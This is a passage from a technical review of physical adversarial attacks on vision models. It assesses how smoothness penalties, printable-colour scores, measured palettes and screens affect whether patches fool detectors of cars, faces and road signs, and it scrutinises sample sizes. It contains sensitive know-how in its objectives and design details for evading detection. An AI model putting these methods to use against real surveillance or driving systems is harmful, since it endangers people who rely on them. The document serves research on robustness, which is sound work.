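A print on a car 40 metres away is a much harder test of the pattern. Du and colleagues optimised a patch of about 1.19 by 0.84 metres for car roofs, and three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide, for the ground around a car. They used a TV weight of 2.5 for all the patterns. They printed the patterns on coated paper and filmed them from the tenth floor of a building and from a drone 60 metres up.

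Woo and Lee took the values in their table of physical results from Du and colleagues, whom they credit, and ran no new printed trials. They therefore have no printed results for their seven strips with different TV weights.

In the printed trials, Du and colleagues divided the car's average objectness score with the patch by its average score without it. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives a reduction that is roughly comparable with the digital AORR. The printed results here are for parked cars, in sunlight except for the blue car, which stood in shade:

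| Scene and placement | Digital, random pattern | Digital, optimised pattern | Printed, optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 29.0% | 71.2% | grey car 75%, white car 72% |
| Side street, strips on the ground | 22.0% | 81.4% | grey car 57%, white car 25% |
| Car park, roof | 51.3% | 87.8% | grey car 49%, white car 25%, blue car 79% |

In the side street, the roof patch worked as well in print as it had digitally. It also reduced the score by 66% to 80% in shade and on moving cars. The strips were the stronger attack in the digital tests, but in print they lost about 30% of their effect on the grey car and about 70% on the white one.

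Woo and Lee attribute the reversal to placement. A roof patch moves with the car and stays visible, while strips on the ground work only if they are in the right position relative to the car. Software controls this position precisely in a digital test, but on a real street, small placement errors, a change of viewpoint or an object in the way can disrupt the strips' effect.

Face recognition tests give some support to this explanation. Using 1,000 face images, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022) found in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* that a pattern optimised for one part of a face usually works only close to that part. The model's confidence in the wrong identity fell as they moved the pattern away. The tests were digital, so neither printing nor roughness can explain this drop.

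The strips may also be less effective because they are so narrow. If a strip is only about two pixels wide in the detector's input, a slight blur mixes its colours with the road on both sides. A TV penalty can't prevent this, because it smooths the colours inside the strip and doesn't apply to its outer edges.

The car-park results are harder to interpret. The optimised patch reduced the grey car's score by 49% and the white car's by 25%, while random patterns reduced scores by 51.3% in the digital test of the same scene. Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern, so the effect on these two cars might come simply from covering part of the roof. The blue car's score fell much more, but it was already noticeably lower before they added the patch.

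The experiment is smaller than its 7,351 video frames suggest. At 25 frames per second, they amount to just under five minutes of video, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. The comparison between printed patterns on the roof and on the ground uses two cars. Du and colleagues did not test every combination, citing the need for aviation approval, staff availability and changing outdoor conditions.

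Because every patch had the same TV weight, smoothness can't explain why one placement stayed fully effective and the other lost so much of its effect. The trials show that patches with this weight can work from 40 metres, but not whether patches without TV would have worked too.

### Patterns on a screen

Displaying the pattern on a screen removes ink spread and the printer's limited gamut, but the effects of the lens, the sensor, the camera's processing and the resizing remain. Comparing screens with prints can therefore help show why smoothness matters. A total variation penalty should help much less on a screen if smoothness matters mainly because ink blurs fine detail, but it should still help if the camera is the reason. Screens aren't perfect substitutes for paper, since they emit their own light and have a pixel grid that can interfere with the camera's.

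To make physical tests repeatable, Bagley and colleagues attached a flat screen to life-sized cardboard figures of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They could then switch between patches without moving anything. Patches are hard to compare fairly on real people, because the person's pose, the patch's position and the light all change between attempts. Bagley and colleagues also object that many papers present isolated successes, which hide how often a patch fails.

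They filmed each figure from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below. They took the detector's highest score in each frame and averaged these scores for each patch. A black screen and a screen of random noise served as baselines. These baselines matter because the detector's confidence also fell with distance when the figures had no optimised patch.

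Bagley and colleagues found that their superpixel patches usually lowered the score more than the patch of Thys and colleagues did, at most distances and angles. They graph these results but give no overall average. All the trained patches tended to weaken with distance, but the curves contain large spikes. At some steep angles, a patch worked surprisingly well even though the camera saw much less of it.

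The main comparison was between patches with and without superpixels, all with a TV weight of 2.5, so it tests one way of making a pattern coarser but not the TV penalty. Even for superpixels, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because separate optimisation runs can produce very different patches. When Bagley and colleagues re-optimised Thys and colleagues' patch without the colour penalty, the detector's average precision in the digital test was 44.60%, compared with 24.97% for the original patch. Removing a restriction should not weaken an attack that much, so much of the difference may come from the new run.

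Both kinds of patch worked less reliably on real people than on cardboard figures. They suppressed detection only some of the time and failed for most changes of position and rotation. Bagley and colleagues also tried the displayed patches on detectors they had not used in the optimisation. They considered the results too poor to report, which suggests that a smooth or coarse pattern can be captured well by the camera and still fail against a model it was not made for.

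*From Pixels to Reality* compares patterns made with and without a total variation (TV) penalty, shown on a phone screen to a commercial face-recognition camera whose internal model was unknown. Each of five volunteers had five patterns per method and tried each pattern five times, which gives 125 trials per method. An attack succeeded if the camera gave an identity other than the volunteer's.

| Method | Success against the camera |
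|---|---|
| Three earlier methods | 24%, 24% and 28% |
| New method without TV | 48% |
| New method with TV | 56% |

The pattern made without a total variation (TV) penalty did worse against the camera, although the researchers had argued that a pattern shown on a screen doesn't need the penalty. It was also slightly weaker against the two other face-recognition systems they tested.

However, a difference of 8 points is not strong evidence for TV. If all 125 trials were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. The effective sample is probably smaller, because repeated trials of one pattern on one person tend to give the same result. All five success rates are multiples of 4%, which would be unlikely if each trial had counted separately. They look more like results for 25 patterns, of which 14 succeeded with TV and 12 without. In that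 case, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time.

The version without TV still smooths the pattern, because both versions replace groups of pixels with their median, which suppresses isolated specks. The benefit of TV might be larger without this step. TV gave a small advantage on all three systems, so it may have helped the pattern transfer to unfamiliar models rather than remain effective when photographed.

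The researchers didn't test printed copies, so their results can't show whether total variation matters more on paper than on a screen. They also don't name the camera or give its distance from the volunteers.

### Small effects and small samples

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, a 2023 survey, attributes the wide use of TV to its "evident benefits and effectiveness". The physical comparisons described here are much less conclusive. With plain TV, the survival rate of printed portraits was about 5 points higher and the success rate of phone-displayed patterns was 8 points higher, but either difference could be due to chance. The portrait comparison also excludes the patterns that plain TV had already made fail digitally.

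Larger samples could settle the matter. An experiment would need roughly 1,300 independent prints with TV and 1,300 without to detect a rise from about 30% to 35% four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 48% to 56% would require about 600 trials of each kind. Testing the same faces and targets with both kinds of pattern would reduce these numbers, perhaps considerably, because much of the variation comes from the faces.

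In theory, TV should help more as the camera moves away, since each camera pixel then averages a larger part of the pattern, but these experiments also did not test this. Singh and colleagues compared the penalties at about 15 cm. The trials at 2 to 9 metres and at 40 to 60 metres used the same TV weight for every patch, so they had no rougher patterns for comparison.

TV could therefore help only a little at close range and still help a lot at a distance. But simulating changes of scale during the optimisation may already remove most of the detail that a distant camera would lose, in which case adding TV would make little difference.

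The missing comparison could use existing methods. Bagley and colleagues had already optimised superpixel patches with TV weights of 0 and 2.5 for their digital tests, and they could have shown both sets on their screen at the same distances and angles. Ordinary patches would be more informative, because superpixels already remove isolated noise. Repeating the test with several cameras, and with several optimisation runs for each weight, would separate the effect of TV from the quirks of one camera or one unusually good patch.

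## Printable colour as a constraint

A smooth pattern can still fail in print if the printer can't produce its colours. The non-printability score (NPS) penalises such colours by measuring how far each pixel's colour is from a list of printable colours, not from the clean image. A red patch on a white wall therefore has a score of zero if that red is on the list, however large the perturbation's l_p norm. The score also ignores where the pixels are, so it doesn't penalise noise made of printable colours.

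### Two versions of the score

Let C be the list of printable colours, each with red, green and blue values between 0 and 1. Sharif and colleagues multiply a pixel's distances to all the colours on the list, while Thys and colleagues use only the distance to the nearest one. Both then add up the results over the pixels pᵢ:

$$\mathrm{NPS}_{\text{product}}=\sum_i\prod_{c\in C}|p_i-c|,\qquad \mathrm{NPS}_{\text{nearest}}=\sum_i\min_{c\in C}|p_i-c|$$

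Suppose the list contains a near-black (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), a near-white (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and a dull red (0.7, 0.2, 0.2). With Euclidean distances, single pixels score as follows:

| Pixel | Distance to near-black | Distance to near-white | Distance to dull red | Nearest form | Product form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull red (0.7, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure black (0, 0, 0) | 0.17 | 1.56 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
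| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Pure red (1, 0, 0) | 0.91 | 1.28 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Both forms give zero penalty to a colour on the list, but they rank other colours differently. In the nearest form, pure red has a slightly lower penalty than mid-grey. In the product form, its penalty is twice that of mid-grey, because pure red is far from two of the three listed colours, while mid-grey is moderately close to all three.

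The product also depends on the length of the list. Listing every colour twice leaves the nearest form unchanged but squares each pixel's product, which lowers the score of pure red from 0.48 to 0.23. With 30 colours at a distance of 0.6 each, the product is about 0.0000002. A penalty weight chosen for one form therefore cannot be reused for the other.

The nearest-colour form of the printability penalty pulls every unprintable pixel towards its closest listed colour with the same force, however far away that colour is. Two neighbouring pixels of almost the same shade can end up with different colours if they are closest to different entries in the list. The smoothness penalty counteracts this by pulling neighbouring pixels towards similar colours.

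### What a colour list leaves out

The example penalises mid-grey, although a printer that can produce near-black and near-white can also produce the greys between them. This happens because the list only samples the printer's gamut, which is a continuous range of colours.

The formula does not specify where the list of printable colours comes from. A list made by printing and photographing a colour chart applies to that printer, paper and camera, so a list copied from another project may not match any of the designer's own. Shrestha and colleagues object that studies usually compute the score with a generic set of colours, even though the inks and the printed material together determine the gamut.

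NPS also doesn't predict how the printer will reproduce a given colour value. The dull red on the list might be what the camera recorded when the file specified pure red. If the designer sends the printer the dull red, the print may come out duller still, even though the score is zero.

Lighting causes a similar problem, since a list of printable colours photographed under one lamp is inaccurate under another. Randomly varying the brightness during optimisation compensates for part of this, but not for changes in the colour of the light.

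Distances between red, green and blue values match human vision poorly, so Shrestha and colleagues use CIEDE2000, a formula that estimates how different two colours look to people. It is better for judging whether a print looks like its design, but not necessarily for predicting whether an attack survives, because the model receives the numerical colour values.

### Measuring one printer

Shrestha and colleagues replaced the generic list by printing their 216-colour chart with the printer and material they meant to use. They scanned the print, straightened the scan using markers at the corners, and measured each colour. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4 CIEDE2000 units, and 5% of the colours were off by more than about 25. The smallest difference people notice is about 1 unit.

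The software reduces the measured colours to a palette of eight and adds the colours of the reference design. It then replaces the decal's colours with colours from this palette, so an unprintable colour can't remain in the result. The penalties only guide the optimiser towards good choices. One of them is a softened version of the nearest-colour distance:

$$-\beta\log\sum_{c\in C}e^{-\Delta E(p,c)/\beta},\qquad \beta=0.25$$

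ΔE is the CIEDE2000 colour difference. The soft minimum lets more than one palette colour affect the gradient. If ΔE is in its usual units, however, a palette colour one unit further away than the nearest has only 2% of the nearest colour's influence. In that case, the term behaves almost exactly like the nearest-colour form of Thys and colleagues, except when two or more palette colours are almost equally close.

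### The same decal with two palettes

Shrestha and colleagues then optimised two versions of their roof decal, one with a palette from a uniform cube of digital colours and the other with the measured palette. All seventeen recorded settings were the same for both, including the decal's size, the number of steps and the training images. They repeated each optimisation with three random seeds.

The attack had white-box access to the detector RetinaNet and the segmentation model SegFormer-B0, which assigns a class to every pixel. It was tested on eleven models. One of them, CLIPSeg, takes its class from a text prompt and was tested with three prompts, making thirteen conditions in total. With one of those prompts, CLIPSeg never found the vehicle even without a decal, which leaves twelve results.

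The test images were 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles. An attack succeeded if the model found the vehicle in the clean image and lost it when the decal was added. The control is the reference design without any optimisation, at the same size and in the same place:

| Model | Control | Digital palette, mean | Measured palette, mean | Difference | Do the three-seed ranges separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
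| DeepLabv3-R101 (segmentation) | 0.173 | 0.655 | 0.775 | +0.120 | yes |
| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation) | 0.001 | 0.106 | 0.147 | +0.041 | yes |
| FCN-R50 (segmentation) | 0.012 | 0.187 | 0.213 | +0.025 | no |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T (segmentation) | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.060 | +0.010 | no |
| SegFormer-B2 (segmentation) | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.017 | +0.005 | yes |
| UPerNet-Swin-T (segmentation) | 0.003 | 0.037 | 0.035 | −0.003 | no |
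| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 0.326 | 0.553 | 0.434 | −0.120 | yes |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 0.370 | 0.536 | 0.414 | −0.122 | yes |
| RetinaNet (detector) | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.051 | −0.002 | no |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.027 | −0.007 | barely |
| FCOS (detector) | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.056 | −0.010 | yes |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.044 | −0.018 | yes |

The measured palette was clearly better against three of the six fixed-class segmentation models, and clearly worse against CLIPSeg and two of the four detectors. In the first run, it was better against all six of those segmentation models, but after the repeats three of these results were unresolved, and one of the three had changed sign.

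Some of the clear differences are small or apply to only part of the test set. DeepLabv3 found only 27% of the vehicles in the clean images, so its gain of 0.120 applies to about a quarter of the test set. The gain on SegFormer-B2 is about eleven of roughly 2,200 views. With three runs on each side, the ranges would not overlap by chance about one time in ten. They don't overlap in seven or eight of the twelve rows, far more than chance would predict, but all twelve rows use the same six decals, so they aren't independent.

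The comparison is also only between two restricted palettes, so it doesn't show that limiting the colours makes an attack stronger than leaving them free. In a separate pair of runs with a smaller decal, the success rate against SegFormer-B0 fell from 0.042 with no constraints to 0.001 with all four (the band limit, the anchored TV penalty, the palette and the reference design).

The simulation also renders the digital-palette decal in colours that the printer could not have produced. That decal's median colour was 8.0 units from the nearest printable one, against 0.0 for the other decal. The test therefore leaves out the main benefit of using a measured gamut, which is to avoid losing colour in print.

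### An ordinary decal as the control

A model may miss a vehicle because something covers part of it. Shrestha and colleagues therefore subtract the control's success rate to get a net rate, the part due to the optimised pattern. Against FCOS, the measured-palette decal succeeded in 5.3% of cases in the first run and the ordinary decal in 4.9%, so the optimisation added 0.4 percentage points. No detector had a net rate above 2.6% with either palette. CLIPSeg had high raw rates, but an ordinary cargo marking alone made it miss about a third of the vehicles.

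The control doesn't affect the comparison between palettes, because it is the same for both decals, but it matters for judging whether the attack is strong. Without such a control, a published detection rate could mostly reflect the effect of covering part of the object.

The net success rate also depends on the choice of control. In the run against SegFormer-B0, the measured-palette decal had a success rate of 0.127, compared with 0.001 for the reference design and 0.082 for a plain grey square of the same size. The decal's net rate is therefore 0.126 against the reference design but only 0.045 against the grey square. The reference design may help the model recognise a vehicle, which would make it a weak baseline.

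### Dullness, number of colours and hue

A natural explanation for the gains is that printable colours are duller and leave the optimiser less freedom, which pushes it towards coarse patterns that survive at a distance. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with eleven more decals, one run each, against SegFormer-B0:

| Palette | Colours | Mean chroma | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gamut | 8 | 32.8 | 0.151 |
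| Same hues, half the chroma | 8 | 16.4 | 0.103 |
| Same hues, 1.5 times the chroma | 8 | 47.7 | 0.146 |
| Same hues, twice the chroma | 8 | 58.6 | 0.142 |
| Three measured colours | 3 | 31.9 | 0.110 |
| Five measured colours | 5 | 31.7 | 0.119 |
| Sixteen measured colours | 16 | 34.0 | 0.107 |
| Thirty-two measured colours | 32 | 33.7 | 0.126 |
| Random hues, A | 8 | 30.2 | 0.035 |
| Random hues, B | 8 | 32.8 | 0.113 |
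| Random hues, C | 8 | 27.5 | 0.136 |

Repeated runs with the same palette had a standard deviation of about 0.018, so the more vivid palettes did about as well as the measured one. Only the very dull palette did worse. The digital palette's chroma, 54.6, falls between those of the more vivid palettes, so dullness doesn't explain the measured palette's advantage.

Success rate shows no trend with the number of colours either, but this evidence is weaker because palettes of different sizes also contain different colours. The random palettes kept the lightness and approximate chroma of the measured colours and changed only the hues, yet their success rates ranged from 0.035 to 0.136. That variation could hide a moderate effect of the number of colours. No run varied the smoothness of the pattern separately, so the ablation tests that part of the explanation only indirectly.

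The choice of hues in the palette seems to matter most, though Shrestha and colleagues do not settle why. The measured palette scored highest of the eleven, but three random palettes are too few to tell whether it is exceptional. The result also comes from a single model, and the main comparison shows that other colours can work better on other models.

### The printed decals

Shrestha and colleagues printed only the measured-palette decal, so they did not compare the palettes physically. They put it on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, under three kinds of lighting. The photographs could stand in for aerial views because shrinking the vehicle and the camera distance by the same factor leaves the vehicle's size in the image unchanged.

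In 21 pairs, the equivalent altitude was within the simulated range of 19 to 63 metres. RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 clean photographs and in all 21 with the decal. If n independent trials produce no success, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}=1-0.05^{1/21}\approx0.133$$

The simulated rate for near-vertical views was 0.121, just below this limit. If that were the true rate, 21 independent trials would all fail about 7% of the time. So although the trial detected no transfer from simulation to print, it doesn't rule it out.

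The limit is probably too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. If pairs from the same pose tend to succeed or fail together, the effective number of trials is closer to seven, and the limit rises to about 0.35.

The detector's confidence fell by 0.024 on average, but almost all of the drop came from one pose. Without that pose, the average drop was 0.003. The decal did succeed once at very close range, where the equivalent altitude was below the simulated minimum.

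The simulated attack was much stronger against the segmentation models, but they yielded no physical result because only 5 of the 24 clean photographs were segmented well enough to attack. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a rate of 0.121 from zero would take on the order of 100 pairs.

### One patch without the penalty

Bagley and colleagues directly compare patches with and without the non-printability score (NPS) penalty, but the comparison covers only two patches. Average precision in their digital test was 24.97% with the patch of Thys and colleagues, which uses NPS, 44.60% with Bagley and colleagues' own version, which does not, and 92.23% with random noise. Lower precision means a stronger attack, so the patch with NPS was much stronger.

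Much of this gap may come from the new optimisation run. The two patches may differ in random seed, training schedule or software, and comparing a single pair can't separate those effects from the effect of NPS.

Bagley and colleagues also optimised the two superpixel patches in the same test without NPS, and both were stronger than the patch with the penalty. This is evidence against a general benefit from NPS. Superpixels change the optimisation in other ways, but the results show that a strong digital attack doesn't need NPS.

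A convincing test would use the same software for both versions, run several seeds of each, and then print the patches. Without printing, it would measure only a side effect of a penalty meant for printing.

### When the printed colours drift

Designers would have less need for NPS if patches tolerated colour errors. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (Shao, 2023) simulated such errors on patches of 70 by 70 pixels pasted into 1,000 photographs. The patches targeted one copy of the classifier ResNet50 and were tested on a separately trained copy. Some patches had a restricted brightness range to make them less conspicuous, where a value of 1 means no restriction.

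| Brightness range | Unchanged | Same shift for all pixels | 10% random drift | 20% random drift | Slight blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.4% | 90.8% | 87.6% | 83.3% | 47.8% |
| 0.35 | 89.5% | 87.9% | 84.2% | 67.2% | 22.7% |
| 0.24 | 74.2% | 75.3% | 68.6% | 27.3% | 10.1% |

The ordinary patch was much more sensitive to loss of detail than to inaccurate colour, losing more than 40 points with a blur over 3 by 3 pixels but only about 6 with 20% colour drift. The most restricted patch lost nearly 47 points with the same drift. Shao's method pulls colours towards white, where 20% of a value is almost as large as the whole remaining brightness range, so the noise can obscure the pattern.

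Neither colour test closely reproduces how a printer changes colours. A uniform shift preserves all the differences between colours, and random drift changes each pixel independently. A printer alters a given colour in much the same way wherever it appears, and it makes vivid colours duller, which reduces the contrast between red and green areas, for example. Shao also photographed printed patches indoors and outdoors, but gives only example predictions and no success rates.

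### Colour on a screen

Designers often omit NPS for patches displayed on screens, since a list of ink colours is irrelevant there. Bagley and colleagues give this reason and cite *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), in which Hoory, Shapira and colleagues attached flat screens to a car and changed the patches according to the camera's position. YOLOv2 failed to detect the car in up to 90% of video frames.

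A screen still changes the colours. Hoory and colleagues note that sunlight and reflections brighten the display, so they randomly varied brightness, contrast and noise during optimisation.

Such random changes may not be enough. In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) mounted a seven-inch screen on a small robot car to make another robot car's detector mistake nearby traffic signs for stop signs. They photographed many patch-like images on the screen and trained a small neural network to predict the photographed colours and contrast from the original image. During optimisation, they passed every patch through this network before pasting it into a scene.

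Patches that were optimised with the network and changed with the cars' positions succeeded in 18.0% to 39.9% of frames, depending on the sign. Patches optimised without the network worked in simulation but never on the real screen. Printed patches optimised with NPS succeeded in 1.3% to 3.0% of frames, but they also differed from the displayed patches in ways other than the penalty, so these rates are weak evidence about the effect of NPS.

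The network predicts what each colour will become, whereas NPS only penalises some colours. Chahe and colleagues tested the network with one type of screen and one camera. A different pair would probably need new photographs, just as a different printer needs a new chart.

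## Printed perturbations that keep a distance bound

A tight cap on an l_p norm makes a printed attack harder but not impossible. The first printed adversarial images had such a cap and no smoothness or colour penalty, and many still fooled the classifier. Later groups kept a distance term alongside terms for printing and viewpoint, or measured how their printer and camera changed an image instead of smoothing the pattern.

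### Capped images photographed with a phone

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, made no effort to help their images survive printing. They attacked the image classifier Inception v3 and let no colour value change by more than ε = 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. One of their methods was the one-step fast gradient sign method. Another repeats it in steps of size 1 and clips the result back into the budget after each step:

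$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k+\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L(x_k,y)\big\}$$

The iterated method takes 5 steps at ε = 4 and 20 at ε = 16. A variant, the least-likely-class method, moves the image towards the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability.

The researchers printed pairs of clean and altered images on an ordinary office printer and photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5X phone. They held the phone roughly straight above the page in normal indoor light. Codes in the corners of each sheet let the software straighten the photograph and cut out the images.

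For each method and budget, they used 102 random images and another 102 "confident" ones. The classifier had labelled every clean image in the confident set correctly and every altered one wrongly, with at least 80% confidence. An altered image survives if it fooled the classifier as a file and the classifier still gets its photograph wrong:

| Method | ε | Clean photographs correct, random set | Altered photographs correct, random set | Survival, random set | Survival, confident set |
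|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 16 | 79.8% | 36.4% | 87.5% | 94.9% |
| One-step | 8 | 70.6% | 49.0% | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| One-step | 4 | 72.5% | 52.9% | 53.3% | 67.6% |
| One-step | 2 | 65.7% | 54.5% | 38.9% | 50.5% |
| Iterated | 16 | 72.9% | 49.0% | 59.6% | 40.0% |
| Iterated | 8 | 72.5% | 51.0% | 47.9% | 35.3% |
| Iterated | 4 | 63.7% | 48.0% | 47.6% | 22.5% |
| Iterated | 2 | 70.7% | 62.6% | 28.3% | 19.2% |
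| Least likely class | 16 | 71.1% | 60.0% | 27.8% | 12.5% |
| Least likely class | 8 | 76.5% | 69.6% | 13.7% | 11.1% |
| Least likely class | 4 | 76.8% | 75.8% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Least likely class | 2 | 71.6% | 68.6% | 17.9% | 6.9% |

The survival rate overstates the attack's effect, because printing and photographing also cause errors. In the confident set at ε = 2, 6.9% of the least-likely-class images survived, but the classifier also misclassified 7.8% of the clean photographs, so the perturbation had no measurable effect. The one-step method had a clear effect at the same ε, lowering accuracy on the photographs in the confident set from 88.9% to 49.5%.

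On the random set, an attack's strength on digital files was a poor predictor of its strength in print. At ε = 16, the classifier's accuracy under the least-likely-class method was 1.0% on the files but 60.0% on the photographs. Under the one-step method, it was 36.3% on the files and 36.4% on the photographs, and the correct label was still among the classifier's top five guesses for two thirds of those photographs.

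### Why the one-step changes survived

A change of 2 steps can survive printing even though printing errors can be much larger. Sharif and colleagues measured an average printing and scanning error of about 23 steps, and Biton and colleagues found that 99.34% of pixels differed between their digital patches and the printed ones. The change can survive because errors that vary randomly from pixel to pixel largely cancel in their effect on the model, while the attack's changes all push the loss in the same direction.

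Inception v3 takes about 268,000 colour values as input. If the gradient were equally large at all of them, a perturbation of 2 steps would change the loss in proportion to 2 × 268,000. Independent random errors of 23 steps would change it in proportion to 23 × √268,000, which is about 45 times less. The perturbation's real advantage over printing errors is smaller, because real gradients are uneven and many printing errors are systematic. Still, comparing the two magnitudes pixel by pixel understates how well printed attacks can work.

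This estimate, like the one-step method, assumes that the loss changes linearly with the image. Iterated methods recompute the gradient after every small step and can exploit finer features of the model. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the resulting changes depend on one another so delicately that photographing the image disrupts them. Their confident set supports this explanation, because with both iterated methods its examples survived less often than the randomly chosen ones, even though they were the most convincing digitally.

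Perturbations made with the same ε can also differ in l_2 norm. The one-step method changes almost every value by the full ε, so its perturbations have nearly the largest l_2 norm that ε allows. Kurakin and colleagues observed that the iterated methods do not always change values by the full ε, so their perturbations can be smaller in l_2.

They also applied simulated changes to 1,000 images at ε = 16. Altering the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the one-step and iterated attacks and less than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80% or 90% of the iterated attacks.

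### A distance penalty inside a mask

Kurakin and colleagues photographed flat sheets almost head-on. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wanted altered road signs to fool a classifier from many distances and angles. They replaced the hard cap with a weighted norm:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lambda\,\|m\odot\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)+\mathbb{E}_{x_i}\big[L\big(x_i+T_i(m\odot\delta),\,y^*\big)\big]$$

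The mask m confines the perturbation to the sign, and y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. The images x_i include real photographs of the sign from different positions and artificially cropped and brightened versions. T_i turns and scales the perturbation to match the sign in each image. NPS is the product form of the non-printability score. The objective has no smoothness term.

The distance term helps determine where the perturbation goes. The researchers first ran the optimisation with the l_1 norm and a mask covering the whole sign. The l_1 norm penalises every unit of change equally, so the optimiser changes a pixel only if the benefit is large enough. The remaining changes mark the regions where the classifier is most vulnerable. The researchers then placed a smaller mask on those regions and optimised again with the l_2 norm, which penalises slight changes to a pixel very little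 and so tends to spread the perturbation within the mask.

The weight λ also controls how faint the perturbation is. For a right-turn sign, Eykholt and colleagues confined the changes to the arrow and raised λ to keep them subtle. They tested the printed sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The classifier gave the intended wrong label from 11 positions and another wrong label from the other four. Its confidence was low, between 13% and 52%.

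A subtly altered stop-sign poster did better, producing the intended label from all 15 positions and in every sampled frame of a video taken from a moving car. When black and white stickers were put on a real stop sign, a graffiti-like design succeeded from 10 positions, and an abstract design succeeded from all 15 and in 84.8% of the video frames. In these tests, faint changes across a whole printed sign were at least as effective as bold changes to part of a sign.

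The classifier only had to choose among 17 kinds of sign, and Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of each photograph by hand. With random cropping, the success rate of the abstract stickers fell to 70%. The researchers give no norm for the finished posters, so their results show that a printed attack can succeed with a distance penalty, but not how small the perturbation was compared with a budget such as 8/255.

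### Distance as the camera would record it

Athalye and colleagues penalise distance too, but measure it after each simulated change of viewpoint and light:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_t\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))-\lambda\,\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\|_2\big]$$

For a solid object, x is the original surface colouring, x′ the altered one, and t a rendering of the object from a random viewpoint. LAB is a colour space in which equal distances correspond roughly to equally visible differences. The first term rewards confidence in the wrong label y*, and the second keeps the altered object looking like the original.

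The distance is measured after rendering, so it depends on the image the classifier would receive. A change on a side facing away from the camera adds nothing to the penalty in that view, and a change in dim light adds less than it would in bright light. LAB distance is closer to what people see than a norm of raw colour values. But like an l_p norm, it doesn't depend on how the changes are arranged, so it can't replace a smoothness penalty.

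The formula contains no colour penalty either. Athalye and colleagues instead include random colour errors among the transformations, because the accuracy of their 3D printing varied between prints. Using a list of printable colours means assuming that a printer reproduces a colour the same way each time.

For each object and target label, they searched several values of λ for one that kept the success rate in simulation above 90%. They report choosing the smallest such value, although the largest would have kept the object closest to the original.

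Their simulations show roughly how much more distance a wider range of views requires. Flat images that had to withstand moderate rotation and scaling needed an average LAB distance of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per pixel. Solid objects seen from any side needed 5.9 × 10⁻³, about a hundred times more, and still had a lower average success rate (83.4% against 96.4%).

Athalye and colleagues printed two of the objects and took 100 photographs of each from many sides. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in only 2. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. Some of the perturbations in the study were noticeable. The team expects that more accurate printing, or a closer model of the printer's colours, would have allowed smaller ones.

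### Learning what the printer and camera do

A designer can learn such a model from examples. Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, printed 200 images, photographed the prints and trained a neural network to turn each file into its photograph. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) lists training on such pairs alongside random transformations, colour penalties and smoothness as a way to make attacks survive. The network G produces a simulated photograph G(x) of the clean image, and the attack adds its perturbation to that:

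$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_t\big[L\big(t(G(x)+\delta),\,y^*\big)\big]+c\,\|\delta\|_p$$

The researchers reason that printing changes an image most the first time, so an image that already looks printed should change less when it is actually printed. To test this, they printed and photographed 30 images four times in succession. Structural similarity to the original, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 1 to 0.69, 0.54, 0.49 and 0.42. The mean squared error gives less support, because it rose by about 1,790, 1,390 and 1,440 in the first three rounds and by only 230 in the fourth.

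In this method, the bound on the norm of δ limits the distance from the simulated photograph, not from the original file. One real round of printing gave a mean squared error of about 1,790, which is a typical difference of 42 steps out of 255. If the simulation is realistic, the image sent to the printer differs from the original far more than an ε of 8 or 16 would allow, although it may look to a viewer like a slightly dull copy.

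The simulation was also fairly rough. With 200 training pairs, the simulated photographs had a structural similarity of only 0.45 to the real ones, compared with 0.69 for the original files in the repeated-printing test. The two figures may come from different images and alignments, but they are not evidence that the network reproduced fine detail accurately.

Jan and colleagues compared their method with three others on 102 test images, taking more than 3,000 photographs. They report that it did much better, and that the attacks also worked with other viewing angles, cameras, printers and classifiers. If so, the network may be useful mainly for supplying the general look of a printed image, which many devices share.

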